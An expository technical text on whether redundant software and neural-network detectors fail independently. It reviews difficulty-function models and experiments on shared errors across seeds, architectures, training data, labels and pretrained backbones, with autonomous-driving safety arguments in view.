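Programs that share a mistake can also fail mostly on different inputs. Four of the 27 programs in the 1986 experiment compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in some borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson found that this mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Another shared mistake caused failures that overlapped much more. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can test whether the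 angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

Comparing only the lists of faults in two programs would therefore have been a poor way to predict their joint failures. Separating the teams did not help much either. In a preliminary analysis of the 1986 experiment, every common fault involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. Walker and Caglayan concluded that using different sites was not enough to reduce related errors significantly.

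### The difficulty function

Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the problem gave them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had modeled that sort of observation mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

Eckhardt and Lee's model starts from all the programs that a development process could produce, some more likely than others. For each input x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee call this the intensity of coincident errors, and the word "difficulty" comes from later work. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate it with a population of four programs. Two of them, which a team would write with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, fail on the same input, so the difficulty of that input is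 0.6.

Now draw two programs independently, which is the ideal that separate development aims at. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The expected joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over the inputs that arrive. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

expected joint failure rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

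The mean difficulty is also the average failure rate of a single program, so the first term is the joint failure rate we would see if programs failed independently. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Therefore, even programs developed entirely separately will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

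If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins together, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

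With rare failures the effect is much larger. Suppose a program drawn at random fails with probability 0.001 on 99% of inputs, and with probability 0.5 on the remaining 1%. The mean difficulty is:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

Independence would make the joint failure rate the square of that, about 0.000036, or 1 in 28,000. The real expected rate is:

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025

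Both programs fail together on about 1 input in 400, which is about 70 times the rate expected if they failed independently. One program alone fails on about 1 input in 167, so adding the second cuts failures by a factor of only 2.4. Nearly all the joint failures come from the difficult 1% of inputs. If the developers removed every failure on the easy inputs, each program would fail about 17% less often, but the joint failure rate would barely change.

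Adding more versions and taking a majority vote has the same problem. Eckhardt and Lee modeled a hypothetical population of programs with a mean failure rate of 2 in 10,000, in which no more than a tenth of the programs fail on any one input. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. In their model, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions. If more than half of the population fails on some input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it.

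All of these are averages over programs that might have been written, so the model does not predict the joint failure rate of the two versions a company builds. That pair can do better or worse than the average, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that it may have no failures in common. But the model does show that independent failures cannot be inferred from separate development, as the argument for unlike channels does in moving from premise 1 to premise 3.

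### Two processes instead of one

Two teams drawn from the same population share one difficulty function. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that have to work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and colleagues set out the result. Process A now has its own difficulty function θ_A and process B has θ_B. On a given input x both versions fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives:

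expected joint failure rate = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The earlier example changes dramatically if each process has its own difficult 1% of inputs. Each version still fails on about 1 input in 167. Suppose first that the two difficult sets do not overlap at all. On 98% of inputs both failure probabilities are 0.001, and on the other 2% one is 0.5 and the other 0.001. The joint rate is then:

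0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.000011

That is under a third of the independent rate. The table shows what happens as the sets begin to overlap.

| Share of each difficult set that is also difficult for the other process | Expected joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 91,000 | 0.3 times |
| 1% | 1 in 28,000 | equal |
| 10% | 1 in 3,800 | 7 times |
| All | 1 in 400 | 70 times |

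The second row shows the overlap that chance alone would produce between two sets that each cover 1% of inputs. Most engineers would probably call two processes very different if a tenth of what is hard for one is also hard for the other. With that overlap, the joint failure rate is almost ten times lower than with one process, but still seven times too high for premise 4. Different processes can therefore be well worth using even when they don't justify multiplying the failure rates.

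A pair with one version from each process fails together no more often, in expectation, than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. This follows because the product of any two numbers a and b is at most the average of a² and b², where a and b are here the two processes' difficulties on a given input. The mixed pair can still do worse than the better of the two same-process pairs. Littlewood and colleagues warn that if B is much less reliable than A, its versions may fail often enough on A's difficult inputs that two A versions would have been the better choice. The guarantee also applies only to systems in which one correct version is enough. With majority voting among three, mixing processes can make system failure more likely.

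There is little evidence of negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from the Knight and Leveson data and found it positive. They got a negative value from an experiment in which researchers planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Walker and Caglayan applied the model to the NASA programs, treating the universities as different processes. It predicted a modest gain over programs drawn from a single population. When they calculated the results for combinations of the twenty actual programs, mixing programs from different universities made practically no difference.

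### Versions of a neural network

The training recipe for a neural network, meaning its architecture, training data, labelling rules and settings, corresponds to the development process for software, and each run of the recipe produces one version. Two runs with separately chosen seeds are independent draws, which is hard to say of two programming teams that ask the same specification writers questions. Eckhardt and Lee's formula should therefore fit networks from one recipe better than it fitted software. For networks from different recipes, Littlewood and Miller's variant of the formula applies.

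Difficulty is also easier to measure. Littlewood and colleagues thought developers were unlikely ever to estimate θ(x) for real software, because that would take many separately written programs. If a network is small enough to train repeatedly, engineers can run the training recipe fifty times and count how many of the resulting networks fail on each image.

The difficulty of an input, meaning the probability that a newly trained network gets it wrong, depends on what stays fixed between training runs. Suppose one training set in ten contains no wheelchair users, every network trained on such a set misses them, and networks trained on the other sets never do. If each network's training set is drawn at random, the difficulty of a wheelchair user is 0.1, and two networks with separately collected data would both miss the same wheelchair user with probability 0.01. If the two networks share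 a randomly drawn training set, that probability is 0.1. Once the shared set is fixed, the difficulty is either 0 or 1, and retraining with a new seed doesn't change it.

Whether a second channel helps with a hard image depends on why the image is hard. A man in dark clothes on an unlit road is hard for every network that uses the same camera, so such images raise the covariance between the channels' failures however much the training recipes differ. An image that is hard because one network's training data contained nothing like it may be easy for a network trained on other data.

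Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2022, *Trivial or Impossible*) studied how difficulty varies across ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For the networks they studied, 46.0% of the test images were "trivial" (practically every network classified them correctly) and 11.5% were "impossible" (practically every network got them wrong). Label errors did not account for the impossible images. Only the remaining 42.5% could distinguish one network from another. People could tell trivial images from impossible ones with about 81% accuracy.

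Such an uneven distribution of difficulty is enough to produce a high error correlation. Suppose the trivial images have difficulty 0, the impossible ones 1, and all the others 0.3 (an assumed figure). The mean difficulty p is then 0.24 and the variance 0.094. The variance is the excess over independence, which is ρp(1 − p) in the joint failure formula, so the correlation ρ is the variance divided by p(1 − p), or about 0.51. That is not far from the 0.6 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between their small classifiers, although the networks in this example are connected only by the difficulty of the images.

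ImageNet classifiers from before 2022 were much less accurate than a driving system has to be, so the 11.5% figure should not be applied to current detectors. In newer work, though, Nagao and Machida's five detectors all failed on some of the same inputs, as did Kohli's nine language models.

The inputs that matter most to a safety argument may be missing from the test set. If 1 road scene in 10,000 has difficulty 0.5 and the rest have difficulty 0, one network fails on 1 scene in 20,000 and two networks from the same recipe both fail on 1 in 40,000, so the second network only halves the failures. A test of 5,000 scenes would probably contain none of the difficult ones, in which case both networks would pass without an error.

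## What a different seed, architecture or training set changes

The easiest way to add a second channel is to train the same network again from different random initial weights, which takes only computing time. A different architecture takes more engineering, and a separate training set can take as much work to collect and label as the first. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on image classifiers that are much smaller and less accurate than anything a car would use.

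### Eight combinations of two small networks

In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues trained small classifiers in pairs. The two networks in a pair had the same training images or none in common, the same architecture or architectures that differed by one layer, and the same or a different initialiser (the rule for drawing the random starting weights). They trained each of the eight combinations ten times on images of handwritten letters and ten times on CIFAR10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures of animals and vehicles.

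Changing the architecture or the initialiser moved the error correlation by about 0.01 at most, so the table shows only the effect of the training data. The last column comes from the joint failure formula, with the two networks in a pair treated as equally accurate.

| Images | Training data | Error correlation | Average accuracy | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Shared | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
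| Letters | Separate | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR10 | Shared | 0.74 | 72.2% | 23% |
| CIFAR10 | Separate | 0.66 | 66.2% | 26% |

Pairs that matched in all three respects must still have used different random numbers, because otherwise their errors would have correlated at 1. A new seed alone therefore lowered the correlation to about 0.71 on the letters, and also changing the architecture did not measurably lower it further.

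Of the three changes, training on separate data appears to reduce the dependence between failures the most, but the networks trained this way were also less accurate. On the letters, the two effects cancelled almost exactly. On CIFAR10, the pairs with separate data failed together more often than the pairs that shared it (last column).

The loss of accuracy is odd because Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network learned from half of the available images, whether or not its partner used the same half. If so, sharing data should not have affected a single network's accuracy. If the networks with separate data actually had fewer images each, the experiment changed both the overlap and the amount of training data, and some of the drop in correlation may come from weaker training.

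A company with a fixed stock of labelled images faces a tradeoff if it trains two channels on separate data, because each channel gets fewer images. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) split 60,000 training images of handwritten digits between two copies of a network and added their outputs. The pair classified 99.57% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all 60,000.

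Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted their test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, the error correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45. In the most confident groups it was close to 1, so the few errors that a confidence check would not catch were nearly all shared. Wrong labels may explain some of these shared errors.

### Training again from a new seed

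In 2019 Stanislav Fort and colleagues found that networks trained with different seeds, and therefore different starting weights, disagree with one another more than variants sampled around a single trained network do. This helps explain why an ensemble of such networks is usually more accurate than one of them. But two networks can disagree on many images and still both be wrong on many others.

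Meding and colleagues measured that overlap on ImageNet. They started from ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and changed one thing at a time, such as the starting weights, the order of the training images, the learning rate, the architecture or the sample of training data. Kappa between the new network and the original stayed near 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the architecture had about the same effect as allowing small random variations in the graphics processors' arithmetic.

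If failures were rare, a correlation of 0.7 would make a pair at most about 1.4 times better than one channel. But these classifiers got about 30% of the images wrong, and we can't infer from that the correlation between two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000.

### Seven detectors in a simulator

Nagao and Machida got a more hopeful result for architecture in October 2026. They added two detectors to the five they had run on 2,000 simulated street images, then compared all 21 pairs. Three of the seven (YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n) belong to the YOLO family of fast detectors and come from the same developer. The other four (SSD, RetinaNet, FCOS and RT-DETR) have quite different designs. For example, FCOS predicts a box directly from each point of the image, while SSD and RetinaNet adjust a grid of preset boxes.

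Pairs of dissimilar detectors covered more of each other's errors than pairs of similar ones. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage, 0.929, meaning both were wrong on 7.1% of items (real objects plus false alarms). Pairs of YOLO detectors reached only about 0.85. Nagao and Machida conclude that similar detectors add little error diversity.

Their two measures also give a rough error correlation, which is easier to compare with the classifier experiments. One minus coverage is the share of items on which both detectors are wrong, and one minus certainty is the share on which at least one is wrong. These shares add up to the sum of the two detectors' error rates. For YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n they are 15.6% and 25.0%, so the average error rate, p, is 20.3%. If the errors were independent, both detectors would be wrong on about 4.1% of items. Subtracting this from the observed 15.6% and dividing by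 p(1 − p) gives a correlation of about 0.71.

The table applies the same calculation to every possible partner for YOLOv8n, which on its own was wrong on 19.4% of items.

| Partner for YOLOv8n | Both wrong | Rough error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 0.71 |
| SSD | 15.3% | 0.64 |
| YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 0.72 |
| RetinaNet | 10.0% | 0.51 |
| RT-DETR | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| FCOS | 7.8% | 0.33 |

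The correlation between FCOS's and SSD's errors is only about 0.2. The figures assume that both detectors in a pair are wrong equally often. If they are not, the true correlations are somewhat higher.

Using a different architecture did not always improve coverage. Pairing SSD with a YOLO detector gave an average coverage of 0.849, the same as pairing two YOLO detectors, even though SSD has a different design. This is probably because SSD is a worse detector. It had the lowest detection score of the five detectors that Nagao and Machida scored individually, 0.427 against 0.522 for YOLOv8n. Its errors were slightly less correlated with a YOLO detector's than another YOLO detector's were, but it made more of them. FCOS did well with every partner, so some of the apparent benefit of mixing architectures may come from FCOS itself.

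### Why the experiments disagree about architecture

The results are consistent for small changes of architecture. Gottschalk and colleagues added one layer to a small network and found a correlation of about 0.7, the same as between successive versions of YOLO. They did not test architectures as different as FCOS and RT-DETR.

The size of the change cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Meding and colleagues found their trivial and impossible images by comparing 11 very different classifiers. These included a vision transformer (which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other), a network with feedback connections, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. Horia Mania and colleagues had reported in 2019 that ImageNet networks agree on their errors, and Meding and colleagues thought the trivial and impossible images caused this agreement.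 When they removed those images, kappa fell sharply, to nearly zero for many pairs.

That result needs some care, because they chose which images to remove based on how the same kinds of network had performed on them. With only two networks, removing every image on which both are right or both are wrong would leave only disagreements, and kappa could fall as low as −1. With 11 or 13 networks, the selection still biases kappa downward, but much less. A car would also still encounter the impossible images on the road. The finding does suggest why experiments differ: the more a test set consists of very easy and very hard images, the less a change of architecture will seem to matter.

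Detectors can also make more kinds of error than classifiers. A detector can miss an object, invent one, mislabel it or draw its box too far off. Two detectors with different confidence thresholds will make different errors even if they are otherwise equally capable. False alarms from only one detector raise coverage, so they could account for some of FCOS's advantage. A comparison limited to missed objects would show whether they do, but Nagao and Machida report only the combined figures.

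Detectors with different architectures usually also differ in their training. Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues reported in 2021 that the errors of ImageNet classifiers became less correlated as their training methods diverged, and that networks pretrained on other data were among the least alike. If the same is true of detectors, anyone comparing finished products such as YOLO and RT-DETR would credit the architecture with differences that come from the training.

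Doran and Reif's results on digits show that error correlation can fall without joint failures becoming less common. Their main network, which was convolutional, got 42 of 10,000 test images wrong. A second convolutional network, which differed only in storing its internal values with two bits instead of one, was also wrong on 24 of those 42. A fully connected network, which has no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours, was wrong on 25. The researchers do not give these counts, but they follow from the shares of images that both networks got right. The error correlation was 0.53 for the similar pair and 0.30 for the unlike pair, but the fully connected network was no better as a backup. Its correlation with the main network was lower because it made 160 errors in total, most of them on images the main network got right.

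*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of agreement across architectures. The researchers trained ten kinds of classifier to recognise crops in an aerial image that records 204 wavelengths of light for each pixel. The ten included various types of neural network and older methods such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. All ten learned from the same training pixels with the same tuning effort, and the researchers repeated everything with five seeds. All ten were wrong with all five seeds on 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels, about 3%.

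Most of these shared errors were the same mistake. With one seed, 83% of the wrong answers on pixels that all ten missed came from mistaking one particular land-cover class for one other, although the two are never adjacent in the scene. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes look too similar in the recorded wavelengths. If so, changing the architecture would not help, because the sensor did not record the information needed to tell them apart.

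### Larger models

Most of the recent evidence about unlike models comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. In March 2026, Bugaud found that 17 of these models, from eight families, were worth 2.86 independent voters on one benchmark. They were worth 3.59 on TextVQA and 2.49 on GQA.

| Benchmark | Error correlation within families | Error correlation between families |
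|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| TextVQA (text in images) | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| GQA (multi-step questions) | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Choosing a model from another family lowered the correlation by 0.13 to 0.15. Bugaud calls these architectural families, but their members also share training data and pretraining methods, so the drop reflects the combined effect of all three. For rare failures, lowering the correlation from 0.67 to 0.53 would raise the maximum improvement over one channel from about 1.5 times to 1.9 times.

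Adding models did not always improve accuracy. When Bugaud weighted the votes by each model's accuracy, four models from four families got 87.19% on VQAv2, while all 17 got 86.70%. Eight models, the best from each family, matched the full set on GQA and came within 0.07 percentage points of it on VQAv2. On TextVQA, they scored 0.74 points lower than the full set. The largest family was good at reading text, so keeping only one of its members discarded useful votes.

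Running the same model twice gives an idea of how high these correlations can go. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models on following tangled paths in an image and naming eight colours in order. The models choose their words partly at random, so a second run can give a different answer. Kappa between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, although very many wrong sequences were possible. The tasks differ too much to compare these figures directly with Bugaud's, but two runs of Kimi-K3 agreed about as much as two different models from one family did in Bugaud's study.

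*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two text models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It covered 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another, each leaderboard with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Among the 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among the 349, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

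Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature contributes to agreement on errors. On the smaller leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13.5 points. Accuracy mattered less on the larger leaderboard, where the same calculation gives 5 points, while a shared developer added 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6. The most surprising pair was a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

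Wrong answer keys could explain some of the link between accuracy and shared errors. As two models improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" are correct answers to questions with a wrong key, and the models will agree on those. Kim and colleagues do not separate out this effect, but they mention that Goel and colleagues, in concurrent work using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

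### What carries over to detectors

The figures for language models do not apply directly to perception detectors. Language models learn from much of the same public text, while a carmaker can record footage of its own streets. Detectors from different companies may still start from the same pretrained backbone, though. The language models were also tested on questions so hard that they often got 15% or 40% of them wrong, an error rate too high for any safety-critical detector.

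Kim and colleagues also measured only whether two wrong answers match, which matters for misread signs but not for missed pedestrians.

The difficulty function, however, gives a reason to expect more accurate detectors to share a larger part of their errors. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs are difficult, the error correlation between two programs is 0.41. Removing every failure on the easy inputs raises the correlation to 0.50, so the programs become both more accurate and less independent. Training that also made the difficult inputs easier would not have this effect.

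A task closer to detection is drawing a box around an object that someone has described in words. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) compared five models and looked at boxes drawn around the wrong object. For two of the models, 86% and 78% of these errors were on items that at least one of the other four also got wrong. A high share is easier to reach when comparing against four other models than against one. The models the paper names in this comparison are all from the Qwen family, so the figures are weak evidence about models from different developers.

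A new seed or a small design change generally seems to do little to separate errors, which still have correlations around 0.7 in both classifiers and detectors. Large differences in design and training separate them more, with correlations of perhaps 0.2 to 0.5 in Nagao and Machida's simulator, though this result comes from one set of detectors on images from one simulated town. Premise 4 requires a correlation about as small as the failure rate, and none of these experiments found one close to that low.

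### What a second or third network can still buy

Channels can be useful without being independent. Nagao and Machida's first four detectors, YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet and FCOS, had a mean average precision of 0.609 when at least two of them had to support a detection. RetinaNet, the best single detector, scored 0.588. The gain depends on which detectors are combined and how. Accepting any detection from either of two YOLO detectors gave at most 0.509, less than YOLOv8n scored alone.

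Traffic signs are a fairer test of voting, because each network gives one answer per sign. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained three different networks on the same German sign images and tested them on about 6,300 others. The networks classified 94.17%, 97.37% and 98.13% of them correctly. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would have been wrong on about 0.3% of signs. The actual vote was wrong on 2.1%, about seven times as many, and did slightly worse than the best network alone.

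Gao and colleagues got better results with a weighted sum of the probabilities that the networks gave to each sign. Networks that had made fewer dangerous mistakes on a separate set of images got more weight. This raised accuracy to 98.40%, and severe errors, such as reading a 30 km/h limit as 80, fell from 17 for the best single network to 11. These error counts are small, and the best network had 57% of the total weight, so the other two could change the answer only when its confidence was low. Still, a third fewer severe errors is a real benefit if it holds up in larger tests, and it required no new sensors or training data.

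Comparing channels can also turn some wrong answers into warnings. In Doran and Reif's digit test, the convolutional network alone misread 42 of 10,000 images. Accepting its answer only when the fully connected network agreed reduced the wrong answers to 19, but it left 158 images with no accepted answer, most of which the convolutional network had read correctly. A sorting machine can set such items aside for a person to check, but a car at 100 km/h needs a safe way to act without an answer.

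The most favourable results come from simulated driving. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) tested a car with one, two or three detectors in the CARLA simulator as it followed other traffic along a single lane. The detectors were YOLOv5 models of three sizes. To imitate memory faults or attacks, the researchers overwrote weights in a random layer of some detectors with random values. When the car had two or three detectors, at least two had to report the same object in nearly the same place. Otherwise, the car received no new perception output and did not update its speed or acceleration.

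| Detectors in use | Runs with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 |
| One corrupted | 9 |
| Two healthy | 0 |
| One healthy, one corrupted | 6 or 7 |
| Two corrupted | 9 |
| Two healthy, one corrupted | 0 |
| One healthy, two corrupted | 5 or 7 |
| Three corrupted | 8 |

With three detectors, the car survived every corruption of a single detector that the researchers tried. When two of the three were corrupted, the first collision came on average at about frame 272 or 335 of the simulation, compared with frames 89 to 119 when the car had only one detector and it was corrupted. Two detectors helped much less. A healthy detector that never caused a collision by itself was involved in six or seven when paired with a corrupted one that could block its output.

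These results support redundancy against damage to one channel at a time, a kind of fault that aircraft designers already handled with identical copies. They do not show whether the detectors share blind spots, because every healthy detector completed the route on its own without a collision. Wen and colleagues also note that they used one short route on one map. Ten runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 26%.

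## Blind spots that come from shared data, labels and pretrained parts

A blind spot is a kind of input on which a network fails systematically. Two networks can miss the same cyclist for different reasons, and the reason determines whether a second network could have helped. The table lists four ways two networks can come to share a blind spot.

| Why both networks miss the object | Driving example | Could a second network help? |
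|---|---|---|
| The sensor data do not contain the information | A parked van hides a child from the camera | No, if it uses the same camera image |
| The label is wrong | Annotators did not mark people behind the glass of a bus shelter, so both networks learned to treat them as background | Yes, if its developers label those people |
| The training sets lack the same cases or share an accidental cue | Neither set contains a police car flashing its lights at night | Yes, if its training data fill the gap |
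| Both networks contain the same pretrained backbone | The backbone learned to recognise bicycles by their riders, and both networks miss a bicycle lying in the road | Yes, if it starts from another backbone or further training corrects the habit |

The difficulty function measures how hard an input is but doesn't show why. To find the cause, engineers can first ask people to look at the image. If nobody can find the cyclist, the image probably lacks the information. If people see the cyclist but the dataset has no label there, the cause is the missing label. To distinguish a gap in the training data from a weakness inherited from the pretrained backbone, engineers need an experiment, such as retraining one of the networks on the same street images with a different backbone.

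### Too little in the image

*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared camera and lidar detectors and found that distance makes pedestrians harder to detect, especially for the camera detectors. Mostly the same conditions affected each of the camera detectors. This is expected if a distant pedestrian covers too few pixels, because a different network would receive the same few pixels.

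Deliberately damaging the input has a similar effect. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 multimodal models, which take several kinds of input, such as text and images. For each pair, it divided the number of questions both models got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average ratio rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to 0.49 under the strongest corruption, and the number of questions that at least ten models failed rose from 17 to 122.

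But this ratio also rises when models fail more often. Two models with independent errors would have a ratio of 0.17 if each failed on 29% of questions and 0.49 if each failed on 66%. The rise alone therefore does not show that damaged inputs make errors more dependent, although the models did fail together.

### Missing and misplaced labels

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had annotators search again for pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a standard collection of labelled street scenes. The original labels marked 896 pedestrians. The new search found another 228 with no label and 156 whose boxes were badly placed, not counting people less than 25 pixels tall or in areas that KITTI marks as unlabelled.

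Detectors do not always reproduce such gaps. One test, which included the unlabelled areas but only clear cases, had 330 pedestrians with missing or misplaced labels. With its confidence threshold at the lowest setting, the detector YOLOX found 186 of them, and Cascade R-CNN found 260. So both detectors found at least 116 of the same people, and both missed at most 70 of the same people. A car would use a higher threshold, so its detectors would find fewer.

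Testing against the original labels would count those 116 or more shared successes as shared false alarms. Unchecked labels can therefore distort the measured overlap, even in a dataset as widely used as KITTI.

Labelling the second channel's data separately may help less than expected. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) reports that human annotators and model-assisted labelling tools both often miss distant or partly hidden objects. Two companies that share no labels could still omit the same people from their training data, much as separate programming teams made similar mistakes on the same hard cases.

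### Emergency lights at night

In 16 documented incidents, Teslas with Autopilot engaged crashed into parked emergency vehicles. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the vehicles' flashing lights could have contributed. They mounted red and blue lights on a Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 with them on. They had no access to Tesla's own detector, so they ran four public ones on the video: YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

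The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with the lights on. The scores from YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN fell below 0.4 at times, low enough for many systems to ignore the car. The size of the drop differed between detectors. In bright daylight, the scores from all four detectors stayed high.

Feldman and colleagues do not count the frames in which all the detectors lost the car together, but another of their measurements suggests there were some. In a second recording, each detector's confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, matching the flash rate measured by a light sensor. Detectors that respond to the same flashes probably lose confidence at similar moments. The shared frequency does not prove this, since one detector could lose confidence at the start of a flash and another at the end.

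The emergency lights cause flare, which changes the car's colours in the image, so some information may be lost. BDD100K, a driving dataset of 100,000 images used for training, lacks pictures of emergency vehicles with their lights on at night. All four detectors had also learned from COCO, a general photo collection.

The researchers' remedy suggests that the images still contained much of the necessary information. They added artificial emergency lights to about 27,500 night images and trained a copy of the detector on them, so the copy learned from cases that the original's training data lacked. The two detectors ran side by side. The copy received images from which another network had removed the flare, while the original received the unaltered frames. With YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, the average confidence in detecting cars rose by 0.20, and the lower end of its range rose by 0.33.

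Developers who fill gaps in their training data with generated images may create new ones. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared real photographs with the output of four image generators in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. Some things, such as bird feeders, appeared far too rarely in the generated images, and others, such as palm trees, far too often. If two carmakers used the same generator, both training sets could lack the same objects. This is only an inference, because the study tested generators, not detectors.

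### Photographs chosen because one network failed

The best-known evidence of shared blind spots is a set of 7,500 photographs called ImageNet-A. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built it for *Natural Adversarial Examples* by downloading pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, discarding every one that either of two ResNet-50 classifiers got right, and choosing clear images from the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, for example, 8,925 passed the automatic filter and 80 made the final set. The photographs are unaltered, unlike inputs that an attacker builds to deceive a network.

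They then tested networks that had not been used in the selection. A typical classifier correctly identified at least 90% of ordinary photographs of the same 200 kinds of object.

| Network | Correct on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | about 2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with redesigned (Res2Net) blocks | 14.6% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |
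| People (estimate) | about 90% |

People could name most of the objects, so the images contained enough information and few of the labels can have been wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues saw signs that the errors came from accidental cues instead. Classifiers linked snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, presumably because these often appear together in the training photographs. The networks in the table had all learned from the same ImageNet collection.

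Changing the first stage of training made little difference when the later training data stayed the same. A ResNet-50 that first learned to recognise scenes and then trained on ImageNet classified only 1.6% of ImageNet-A correctly. First training on about ten times as many images raised the figure to 11.4%. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, scored about 77%. CLIP was also a larger network, so the data may not account for all of the improvement, but the result shows that these blind spots were not permanent.

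The ResNet-50s had failed on every image in the set, so the table can be used to estimate how often a second network fails when the first has failed. The estimates range from 72% to 98%. At those rates, adding the second network would reduce failures by a factor of 1.4 at best. However, these figures exaggerate the overlap because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only images on which the ResNet-50s gave the correct answer very low confidence, and a second network is more likely to correct a narrow failure than a severe one.

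### What a pretrained backbone passes on

Developers often take a backbone pretrained on millions of general photographs and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own images. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that all models fine-tuned from the same large pretrained model are likely to inherit its defects.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested this by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, training a classifier on the collection, and fine-tuning it on other image sets without yellow squares. Adding the square to test images made the fine-tuned classifiers fail more often than classifiers whose backbone was trained without it. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning updated all the weights than when it updated only the last layer.

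A simple classifier shows why the defect survives. Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel value in an image x by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A function σ turns this score into a probability, and the label y is 0 or 1. Each training step then changes the weights by a multiple of:

(σ(w·x) − y) x

The weight change always points in the direction of the training image x. If none of the new images has any component in the direction of the yellow square, fine-tuning never alters the weights in that direction, so the response to the square does not change. Deep networks are more complicated, but the same reasoning suggests that fine-tuning on street scenes will correct a learned response only if the street scenes trigger it.

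Defects that nobody planted also survived fine-tuning. ImageNet classifiers associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. When Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one on CIFAR10, which has no tennis balls, overlaying a yellow circle on a test image still skewed its predictions. The circle did not affect networks trained on CIFAR10 from random weights.

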